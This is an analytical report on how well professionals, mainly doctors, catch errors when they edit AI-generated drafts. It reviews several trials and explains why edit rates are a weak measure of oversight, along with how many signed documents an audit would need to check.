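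Blind scoring prevents raters from favouring one method only if they can't guess how each text was produced. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomly assigned eye doctors in Kyoto to edit drafts or write from scratch. The raters, who also scored unedited drafts, correctly guessed the origin of 56% to 76% of the doctors' documents. Random guessing among the three groups would have been right about a third of the time.

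The starting point for the comparison also matters. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues had six radiology residents and two medical students in Aachen report on 35 chest X-rays in three ways. The researchers measured agreement with experts using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

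| | Free text | Empty template | Template filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per X-ray | 88 seconds | 37 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Agreement with experts (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The template with AI suggestions saved 63 seconds per X-ray, but the empty template alone saved 51, so a trial without the empty template would have overstated how much time the AI saved. The gain in accuracy, however, came almost entirely from the AI's suggestions.

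### Three radiologists and planted errors

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, by Julián Acosta and colleagues, describes a small trial that comes close to the ideal design. One board-certified radiologist and two residents each reported on 20 chest CT scans, half by editing a standard template and half by editing a simulated AI draft. The researchers had GPT-4 write the drafts from the findings in the original reports and, for half the cases, add one to three errors, such as false or missing findings. An experienced radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

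| | Standard template | AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reports | 29 | 30 |
| Median reporting time | 573 seconds | 435 seconds |
| Clinically significant errors per report | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The averages correspond to 11 errors in total with the template and 8 with the drafts. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a range for the true difference, from 0.45 fewer errors per report with the drafts to 0.23 more. The drafts could therefore have prevented most errors or increased them by about 60%. This range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 59 reports as independent although only three people wrote them.

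The time saving also varied by reader. Average time fell from 717 to 398 seconds for one reader and from 361 to 322 for another, but rose from 947 to 1,015 for the third.

The standard template wasn't a blank page either, because it described a healthy chest, with sentences such as "No pleural effusion". For an abnormal scan, this made it a flawed draft, and a radiologist who overlooked fluid around the lungs would leave a false statement in the report. The AI drafts began with a radiologist's earlier findings, an advantage that a model working from the scan alone wouldn't have.

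Acosta and colleagues found no significant difference in errors between reports that began with planted errors and those written from the template, but they didn't trace what happened to each planted error. About 15 of the 30 drafts would have contained planted errors, 15 to 45 in total. The signed versions had eight significant errors, so if most of the planted errors were serious enough to count, the radiologists probably removed at least about half of them. Four of the seven researchers work part-time for a company that sells radiology AI.

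### Eye surgeons' answers to patients

Sharma and colleagues had three surgeons answer each of 144 questions about cataract surgery. One wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and a third told the model how to revise its draft. Each of the nine surgeons in the study used all three methods. Two other surgeons then rated each answer without knowing how it was written.

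| | From scratch | Direct editing | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time when the surgeon changed the draft | | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Drafts changed | | 34 | 51 |
| Average length of answer in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |

Answers that began as drafts scored significantly better for accuracy, completeness and safety. The surgeons found writing from scratch the most physically and mentally demanding method and instructing the model the least. But editing directly was faster than instructing the model, and it saved time over writing from scratch mainly because the surgeons left most drafts unchanged.

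Raters found the answers that surgeons revised by instructing the model about as accurate as the directly edited ones, and significantly less harmful. These ratings don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that instructing the model introduced errors while direct editing ensured precision. The model did misinterpret five instructions, for example by deleting the second sentence when a surgeon had asked it to remove the third, but it highlighted its changes, which helped the surgeons catch such mistakes. Direct editing also left informal phrasing or mistakes in grammar and punctuation in nine answers.

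The drafts may have looked good partly because the surgeons' own answers were short. When a patient asked about complete rest after surgery, the surgeon replied only, "Complete bed rest is not recommended. You can resume your daily activities." The paper gives this as an example of an inaccurate and potentially harmful answer. Drafts would probably have less of an advantage over answers that surgeons had spent more time on.

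The researchers didn't plant errors, so they couldn't calculate a correction rate, but some drafts contained mistakes. One draft for patients wrongly stated that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye. One surgeon, editing the draft directly, changed the answer to yes. Another, who edited by instructing the model, had it delete the sentence, which removed the false statement without telling the patient the truth.

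### Edited texts that resemble the draft

Drafts can also change which advice a doctor gives. In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six radiation oncologists in Boston each wrote their own replies to 26 simulated messages from cancer patients, then edited GPT-4 drafts for the same messages. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160.

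The researchers sorted the content of each reply into ten categories, such as education and instructions to seek care. The edited replies had a mix of content close to that of the drafts and clearly different from that of the doctors' own replies. Doctors also agreed more on content when they edited drafts than when they wrote their own replies, with a kappa of 0.52 compared with 0.10.

The doctors' edited replies closely followed the drafts, even though the doctors had already written their own answers to the same messages. Some of this resemblance may come from harmless extra advice. But the drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell patients to come in, urgently or otherwise, or to explain what the doctor would do next. A doctor who only removes wrong sentences won't add that information.

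In 12 of 156 assessments, the doctors judged that an unedited draft posed a risk of severe harm or death, usually because it was wrong about how urgent the problem was. Chen and colleagues report these ratings only for the drafts, so the study can't show whether the edited replies were more or less dangerous than those written from scratch.

The Seoul physicians' edited notes were also closer to the drafts than to their own earlier notes (average ROUGE-L scores of 0.83 versus 0.69), although one of the six physicians produced edited notes slightly closer to their own. Three other physicians rated the edited notes more correct than the handwritten ones, at 4.38 versus 4.20 out of 5. Following the draft didn't seem to hurt accuracy on average, but the evidence that it improved accuracy is weak, because the difference was no longer significant when the researchers counted only each rater's first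 look at a case.

Six drafts left out something they should have included, but so did 21 of the 36 notes that the physicians had written by hand for those cases. Auditing only the drafts would have made these omissions seem specific to the AI, although the physicians often made them too.

### Systematic reviewers and consultants

Researchers writing systematic reviews copy large amounts of data from published studies and can check each figure against the original paper. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual human process with one in which a person checked data that Claude had extracted. The comparison ran during six real reviews and covered 9,341 pieces of data. The people who judged errors didn't know which method had produced them.

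The error rate was 9.0% with AI and 11.0% without. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% and 2.7%, so most of the improvement was in minor ones. Omissions were the most frequent error with both methods. Using AI also saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

Management consultants did worse with AI than without it on a task that researchers had designed to mislead the AI. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The correct answer depended on details in interview notes, although the spreadsheet seemed complete. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% were right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received guidance on prompting it.

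The consultants prompted the AI themselves instead of receiving a fixed draft, so this wasn't purely a test of review. Still, the review *AI and jobs* (2025) notes that consultants who kept more of the AI's text tended to do worse. Keeping the text may have caused mistakes, or consultants who didn't understand the problem may have had less reason to change it.

### Why reviewers might follow a flawed draft

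**Anchoring** is the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards the first answer they see. If a draft tells a patient to wait one week, a doctor may consider whether one week is acceptable instead of working out how long the patient should wait. The Boston and Seoul results are consistent with anchoring. But the edited reply would look the same if the doctor still preferred two weeks and kept "one week" because it seemed good enough.

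Researchers could test for anchoring by giving doctors different drafts of the same reply, one saying one week and the other saying two, then asking what they would recommend. None of these trials did so. Varying when the advice appears could also help. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment that altered 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category. Radiologists saw the advice before making their own decision in one part and after an initial reading in another. This separates following a suggestion from revising an opinion. A documentation trial could likewise ask doctors to list their main points before opening the draft.

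To write an answer, a doctor has to think of everything it should contain. One surgeon in Sharma's study described asking, "Am I forgetting something?" Someone reviewing a draft may judge only what is there. If so, doctors given a draft should leave out fewer of the points it includes, and more of the points it lacks, than doctors writing from scratch.

A mammography study offers some evidence, although its AI marked suspicious areas and didn't draft text. Ten readers interpreted the same mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with it. When the AI had missed a lesion, the readers' median sensitivity with AI was only 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that sensitivity was 32% higher without AI.

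The Seoul researchers compared the six omissions only with the handwritten notes. They did not check whether physicians restored the omissions when editing, which would have tested the same idea in text. In Aachen, eye tracking found no significant difference between an empty template and an AI-filled one in how much readers looked at the X-ray. This is some evidence against the idea that drafts stop people checking the source record, though eight readers are too few to rule out a modest effect.

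Fluent prose could make readers less likely to question mistakes. Outside graders found the consultants' AI-assisted recommendations more coherent, even when the recommendations were wrong. This shows that polished writing can impress a reader, but not that it stopped the consultants from noticing the mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent language increases automation bias.

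Two studies offer indirect evidence. In a study with ten readers, better AI explanations made them more likely to accept correct advice and may have increased their reliance on wrong advice, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports that researchers' edits were about 63 characters smaller on average for AI-written abstracts than for human-written ones, but how readable they found an abstract didn't predict how much they changed it. A direct test would put the same errors into polished and clumsy drafts.

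Time pressure is a plausible explanation but untested here, because none of these trials randomly varied how much time people had. Small and colleagues set the same time limit for every summary.

### When a draft lowers total error

Four of the trials allow a comparison between edited drafts, texts written without AI and the AI's own output.

| Trial and measure | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
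|---|---|---|---|
| Khoobi and colleagues, agreement with experts | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, correctness out of 5 | 4.20 | 4.38 | 4.45 |
| Takayama and colleagues, quality of discharge summaries out of 10 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Takayama and colleagues, quality of referrals out of 10 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, correct recommendations | 84.5% | 60% or 70.6% | Wrong by design |

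In Aachen and Seoul, the AI alone did better than people working without it, and human editing made its work slightly worse. In Kyoto, the edited documents scored higher than the unedited drafts and what doctors wrote alone. This suggests that the doctors and the AI had different weaknesses, and that the doctors could fix many of the drafts' problems by checking the patient's record. The Kyoto result is tentative because only 17 doctors finished the trial, one person rated each case, and the difference for discharge summaries could be due to chance. The doctors also didn't clearly save time.

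A simple formula gives the break-even point:

errors in signed version = errors in draft × (1 − correction rate) + introduced errors

A draft lowers total error if fewer errors remain after review than the professional would make writing from scratch. In the San Francisco comparison of hospital summaries, machine drafts averaged 2.9 errors and physicians' own summaries 1.8. If reviewers introduced no errors, they would have to correct at least 38% of the draft's errors to improve on the physicians' own summaries. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught about a third of the flawed replies. A similar correction rate for the summaries would fall just short of that 38%.

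When drafts contain fewer errors, reviewers need to correct a smaller share of them. With 2.0 errors per draft, reviewers would need to correct only a little over 10%, assuming that the errors are equally serious.

The balance also depends on the mix of tasks. When Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave other consultants 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, the quality of their work rose by about 32%. A firm that tested GPT-4 only on those tasks would have expected it to help with the brand recommendation too.

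## Whether edit rates measure oversight

Any organisation that keeps its AI drafts can calculate an edit rate for every signed document. The rate depends on how carefully reviewers check, but also on how many errors the drafts contain and how much reviewers change for other reasons. A high rate therefore does not necessarily mean that reviewers checked carefully.

### Two clinics

The number of words a reviewer changes in an average draft has two parts:

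words changed = (errors in draft × correction rate × words per correction) + words changed in other edits

The other edits are changes to style, wording that insurers want to see, and information the machine never had. Dividing the total by the length of the draft gives the edit rate. The number of errors left in the document depends on only two of these quantities:

retained errors = errors in draft × (1 − correction rate)

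(This leaves out any errors that reviewers introduce.)

Suppose two clinics use the same scribe. Each of its notes is 200 words long and contains two errors, each of which takes three words to correct.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Correction rate | 90% | 20% |
| Words changed to correct errors | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Words changed in other edits | 10 | 20 |
| Edit rate | 7.7% | 10.6% |
| Retained errors per note | 0.2 | 1.6 |

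Clinic B edits more and leaves eight times as many errors. A manager who saw only the edit rates would praise the wrong clinic.

The numbers are invented, but three words per correction is a reasonable guess. The 713 edited passages in the UC Irvine notes that Guo and colleagues read contained 1,804 word-level edits, or about 2.5 per passage.

In this example, a doctor who corrects every error changes only six more words than one who corrects none, which raises the edit rate by three percentage points. The middle half of notes at UC Davis had edit rates from 2.5% to 21.9%, a range of more than 19 points, so differences in other edits could easily hide the effect of correcting every error.

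Rearranging the formula shows what a manager would need to know to get from an edit rate to a correction rate:

correction rate = (words changed − words changed in other edits) ÷ (errors in draft × words per correction)

Comparing the draft with the signed version gives the edit rate but not the share of errors corrected. Suppose a doctor changes 16 words in a draft note that contains two errors. The correction rate is 100% if six of those changes fixed both errors and the other ten were unrelated, but zero if all 16 were unrelated.

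### Better drafts or worse checking

Suppose an upgrade cuts the errors in Clinic A's drafts from two per note to one. The doctors still correct 90% of them, so the edit rate falls from 7.7% to about 6.4% and retained errors fall from 0.2 to 0.1 per note.

The edit rate would fall by the same amount if the drafts stayed as they were and the doctors' correction rate dropped to 45%, so a reader couldn't tell from the edit rate alone which change had happened. The doctors would again correct 0.9 errors per note, but they would leave 1.1, which is 11 times as many as after the upgrade.

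Comparisons between products have the same problem. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five scribes on simulated consultations. Errors with the potential for moderate to severe harm ranged from 1.4 per note for the best product to 6.2 for the worst, whose notes were about half as long. If doctors corrected 90% of these errors at three words each, this would add 0.7 points to the edit rate for the best product and 6.2 points for the worst. Judged by their edit rates, equally careful doctors would seem to be checking very differently, and those with the higher edit rate would be signing notes with more than four times as many of these errors.

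The other edits may also depend on the product. Zhou and colleagues found that UC Irvine clinicians' changes to hedging differed significantly between the two scribe vendors.

### How earlier findings fit

Much of the editing may have little to do with checking for errors, which would explain several results from earlier sections. Ear, nose and throat doctors at UC Davis edited heavily but reported no errors in the drafts they rated. Supervisors often edited g-AMIE's notes, yet Vedadi and colleagues found no significant improvement in quality. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, some physicians edited a flawed reply to a patient and left the planted error in.

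Low edit rates are just as hard to interpret. Residents at NYU Langone changed less of the machine-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, and raters then found more confabulation in the machine-written ones. The radiologists who accepted a growing share of drafts unchanged may have learned to trust a good model, or they may have stopped checking its drafts.

The abstracts that Minder and colleagues studied are an exception, because the experts both edited more than the translators and corrected more errors. Everyone in that comparison worked on the same drafts, so differences in draft quality can't explain the result. But the experts also made more edits to text that was already correct, so the gap in edit rates overstated the gap in errors corrected.

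### What edit rates can reveal

Edit rates do have real advantages. They are cheap, and they cover every document, whereas an expert audit can cover only a few.

They are most informative at zero. A flawed draft that goes out unedited is certain to retain its errors, so the unedited drafts set a minimum:

retained errors per document ≥ unedited share × errors per unedited draft

In Biro's simulation, counting the flawed replies that physicians sent unedited would have revealed roughly half to two-thirds of the misses. The researchers knew which drafts were flawed because they had planted the errors. A hospital would have to check a sample of its unedited drafts to estimate how many were flawed.

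A reviewer may read a draft and still leave it unedited. One eye surgeon in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues said they left an answer alone because "it's not completely wrong". That surgeon had read the draft and presumably had some reservation about it, but the edit log would look the same if they had sent it unread.

A reviewer who never edits is easier to spot. In a study at UC Irvine, Cho and colleagues measured edits by counting dictionary terms. By this measure, moderate editors left 5.5% of note sections unchanged, while the four minimal editors left 100% unchanged. Each clinician had more than ten sections, so this result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The count can miss a corrected dose, but a hospital with a limited audit budget would still do well to start with those four clinicians' notes.

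Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the shares of notes that physicians edit heavily or not at all, as an early sign that physicians are becoming less vigilant. This makes sense if the software stays the same. If Clinic A's correction rate fell from 90% to 20% and nothing else changed, its edit rate would fall from 7.7% to 5.6%. If its notes varied as much as those at UC Davis, the clinic would need roughly 700 notes from before the change and 700 from after to detect the fall reliably. The 31 physicians at UC Davis produced 700 notes in about six days, but the median physician produced 169 in two months. A hospital could therefore use edit rates to detect a change quickly, but not to identify its cause, and monitoring one doctor this way would be slow.

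Comparing edit rates before and after a known change in draft quality is a better test of oversight. A careful reviewer should edit more when drafts get worse, and edits made for other reasons matter less because they appear both before and after the change. Minder's translators changed 3.5 percentage points more text in drafts from the worst translation system than in those from the best, while the experts, who corrected more of the errors, changed 10.6 points more. The two groups differed much more in editing than in correction rates, so the method can only roughly rank reviewers. But a hospital could use it whenever it switches vendors, if someone has counted the errors in a sample of each vendor's drafts.

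Edit rates are most useful as a measure of oversight when nobody has a reason to aim for a particular rate. Doctors who knew that a low edit rate would attract attention could easily make needless edits, as police officers can under Axon's minimum-change setting and translators can when paid by edit distance.

### Studies that compare edits with errors

*Validating Digital Scribes*, a review of how researchers evaluate digital scribes, found that papers often don't justify their choice of measure. It lists edit distance among the most suitable measures for comparing generated notes with handwritten ones, but cites only one study for this. That study appears to be *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), which is also the closest thing to a validation study of edit rates.

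Five GPs each listened to recordings of 57 mock consultations and took their own notes. For each consultation, they then edited five other notes to make them accurate and relevant. Language models had drafted four of these and the consulting doctor had written the fifth, but the researchers didn't tell the GPs this. Finally, the GPs checked each original note against the audio and listed its false statements and omissions. They produced 1,425 edited notes, and the work took each GP about 30 hours.

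Notes with more errors took longer to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Edit distance in characters also rose with the number of errors. That correlation was 0.65 or 0.76, depending on how the researchers combined three reference texts, only one of which was the edited note. Edit distance did about as well as measures that use language models to compare meaning.

The results are good evidence that edit distance reflects the errors in a draft when reviewers are careful, but they don't show that it reflects how careful reviewers are. The same GPs edited the notes and counted the errors, which they copied from their own tracked changes, so an error that a GP overlooked would be missing from both the edits and the count. Moramarco and colleagues in effect compared words changed with errors corrected, not with errors retained.

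The GPs probably overlooked some errors. Agreement between their error counts was 0.54 for false statements and 0.37 for omissions, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both figures are below 0.67, which the paper cites as the lowest acceptable level. Moramarco and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to human error and partly to style, since some GPs record much more detail than others. A lead clinician rechecked two of the doctor-written notes and agreed with the GPs about two false statements in one of them. In the other, the supposed errors were reasonable inferences by the consulting doctor.

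The correlation would probably be weaker with a current scribe. The drafts in this study averaged 10.5 errors, so corrections must have accounted for much of the editing. With one or two errors per draft, other edits would make up more of the total. The GPs also had the audio and their own notes beside the draft, which doctors usually don't have at the end of a clinic.

Omissions were more closely related to editing time than false statements were (0.78 versus 0.60). The researchers suggest that typing a missing fact takes longer than deleting or changing a wrong one. If so, the number of words per correction also varies, and a scribe that omits facts will produce a higher edit rate than one that makes the same number of false statements, even if doctors correct both equally well.

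Doctors in an even smaller study differed in what they edited. *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2021) describes one who edited when there were substantial problems and another who edited extensively. One physician became so frustrated with a draft that they pasted in the note they had already written from scratch. Measured by edit rate, that draft would count as almost completely rewritten, whether or not the pasted note contained fewer errors.

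The translation experiment by Sarti and colleagues provides a more independent test, because other professionals counted the errors left in the finished texts. Groups that changed a larger share of the text showed only a weak tendency to leave fewer errors (a correlation of about −0.15). But eight groups of three translators are far too few to rule out a strong relationship in either direction.

No published study seems to relate edit rates to an independent count of the errors retained in signed clinical notes. O'Kane and colleagues found that even measures of editing effort are uncommon. Taylor and colleagues write that they are now studying how vendors' editing figures correlate with physicians' ratings of drafts. This would be useful for showing whether physicians edit more when they notice more errors, but it would not measure the errors that remain in signed notes. A direct test would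 have independent auditors count the errors in both the draft and the signed version, then compare each physician's edit rate with their correction rate.

### Sorting edits and counting additions

Sorting edits by purpose would remove some of the ambiguity. If the two clinics counted only the words that corrected errors, Clinic A would score 5.4 and Clinic B 1.2, which ranks them correctly. But sorting still wouldn't show whether the drafts had improved or the checking had worsened, because Clinic A corrects 0.9 errors per note in both situations.

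Some evidence suggests that sorting edits can separate useful ones from misleading ones. Jeong and colleagues trained language models on simulated clinician edits to hospital summaries. Training on all the edits brought the models' summaries closer to what clinicians write, but also added content that the patients' records didn't support. In eight of ten cases, reviewers judged these summaries less faithful to the record than the original model's. When the researchers removed unsupported edits before training, the new summaries were at least as faithful as the original model's in nine of the ten cases. A hospital that counted every edit as a corrected error would similarly fail to separate useful edits from misleading ones.

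Expert sorting is slow. In one of Jeong's tests, nurse practitioners spent 22.5 hours on 75 judgements, or 18 minutes each. Software can already separate clinical edits from stylistic ones fairly well, but most edits in the UC Irvine sample changed clinical content, and only 11.6% changed terminology and 7.2% style. Finding out which clinical edits corrected an error still requires checking the source record.

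An edit rate should also count additions, which retention rates leave out. Of the 1,804 word-level edits at UC Irvine, 556 (31%) were insertions. Doctors correct omissions by adding text, and omissions made up 64 (45%) of the 142 errors that physicians reported at UC Davis. A retention rate like the one Kang and Zhang report would not count corrections of those omissions.

### How many signed documents to check

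Edits don't show what reviewers missed, even when every edit is sorted correctly. Checking a large enough random sample of signed versions against the source record can reveal those missed errors. The sample size needed depends on how rare the errors are and what the organisation wants to know.

If a share *p* of signed documents contains a serious error, the chance that a sample of *n* documents includes none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *n* is roughly 3 ÷ *p*, so a sample of that size has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Measuring the share requires a larger sample, and showing that it has changed requires an even larger one.

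| Signed documents with a serious error | To find at least one | To estimate the share to within half its value | To detect a halving (each period) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 140 | 430 |
| 5% | 59 | 290 | 900 |
| 2% | 149 | 750 | 2,300 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,500 | 4,700 |

(The third column uses 95% confidence. The last assumes an 80% chance of detecting the change.)

The bottom rows are probably the realistic ones for visit notes. Physicians at UC Davis reported a serious error in 5.3% of drafts. If they corrected 80% of these, about 1% of signed notes would still have one. A hospital would then need to check about 300 notes to be fairly sure of finding at least one. If it found none, the true share could still plausibly be as high as 1%.

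Auditing individual doctors this way is mostly impractical. At a 1% error rate, an auditor who checked the median UC Davis physician's entire output for the two months still couldn't be fairly sure of finding one error.

Auditors also miss errors. If a single auditor misses 22% of them, as the annotators in the 2016 dictation study did, the sample must grow from 299 to about 380. The hospital must also define an error before the audit and keep to that definition. When Fox and colleagues applied different standards to the same drafts, the error rate varied far more than it would with any likely change in how carefully doctors review.

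Checking would take substantial time but would be feasible for a large organisation. Moramarco's GPs spent about 32 minutes per consultation, including editing five notes. At that pace, 300 visit notes would take 160 hours, though checking only one note per consultation should be quicker. At VeriFact's pace of 73 minutes for a 30-statement summary, 300 hospital summaries would take 365 hours.

Software could reduce the work by suggesting where to look. Fox's models flagged 13,678 possible errors in 565 drafts, and filtering and cross-checking cut these to 618, about one per draft. A person could review that many, although the filtering seems to have discarded some real errors.

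Edit rates can help direct the audit. If unedited notes are more likely to contain errors, auditors can check a larger share of them, as long as they also sample edited notes and weight the results by each group's share of all notes. Suppose 15% of a clinic's notes are unedited, and the audit finds serious errors in 4% of those and 1% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.15 × 4% + 0.85 × 1%, or about 1.5%.

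CHAI recommends a safety review and root-cause analysis whenever a signed note turns out to contain an error that could cause moderate to severe harm. An audit would find such errors before a patient or another doctor did.

If the auditors check the drafts as well, they can calculate the correction rate directly. They need about 100 draft errors to estimate it to within ten percentage points. At the error rates physicians reported at UC Davis, that takes about 240 drafts for errors of any severity and about 1,800 for serious errors alone. Planting errors in drafts would be much quicker, but believable ones are risky in real records. A hospital would need a reliable way to remove any that the doctor missed before anyone acted on the note.
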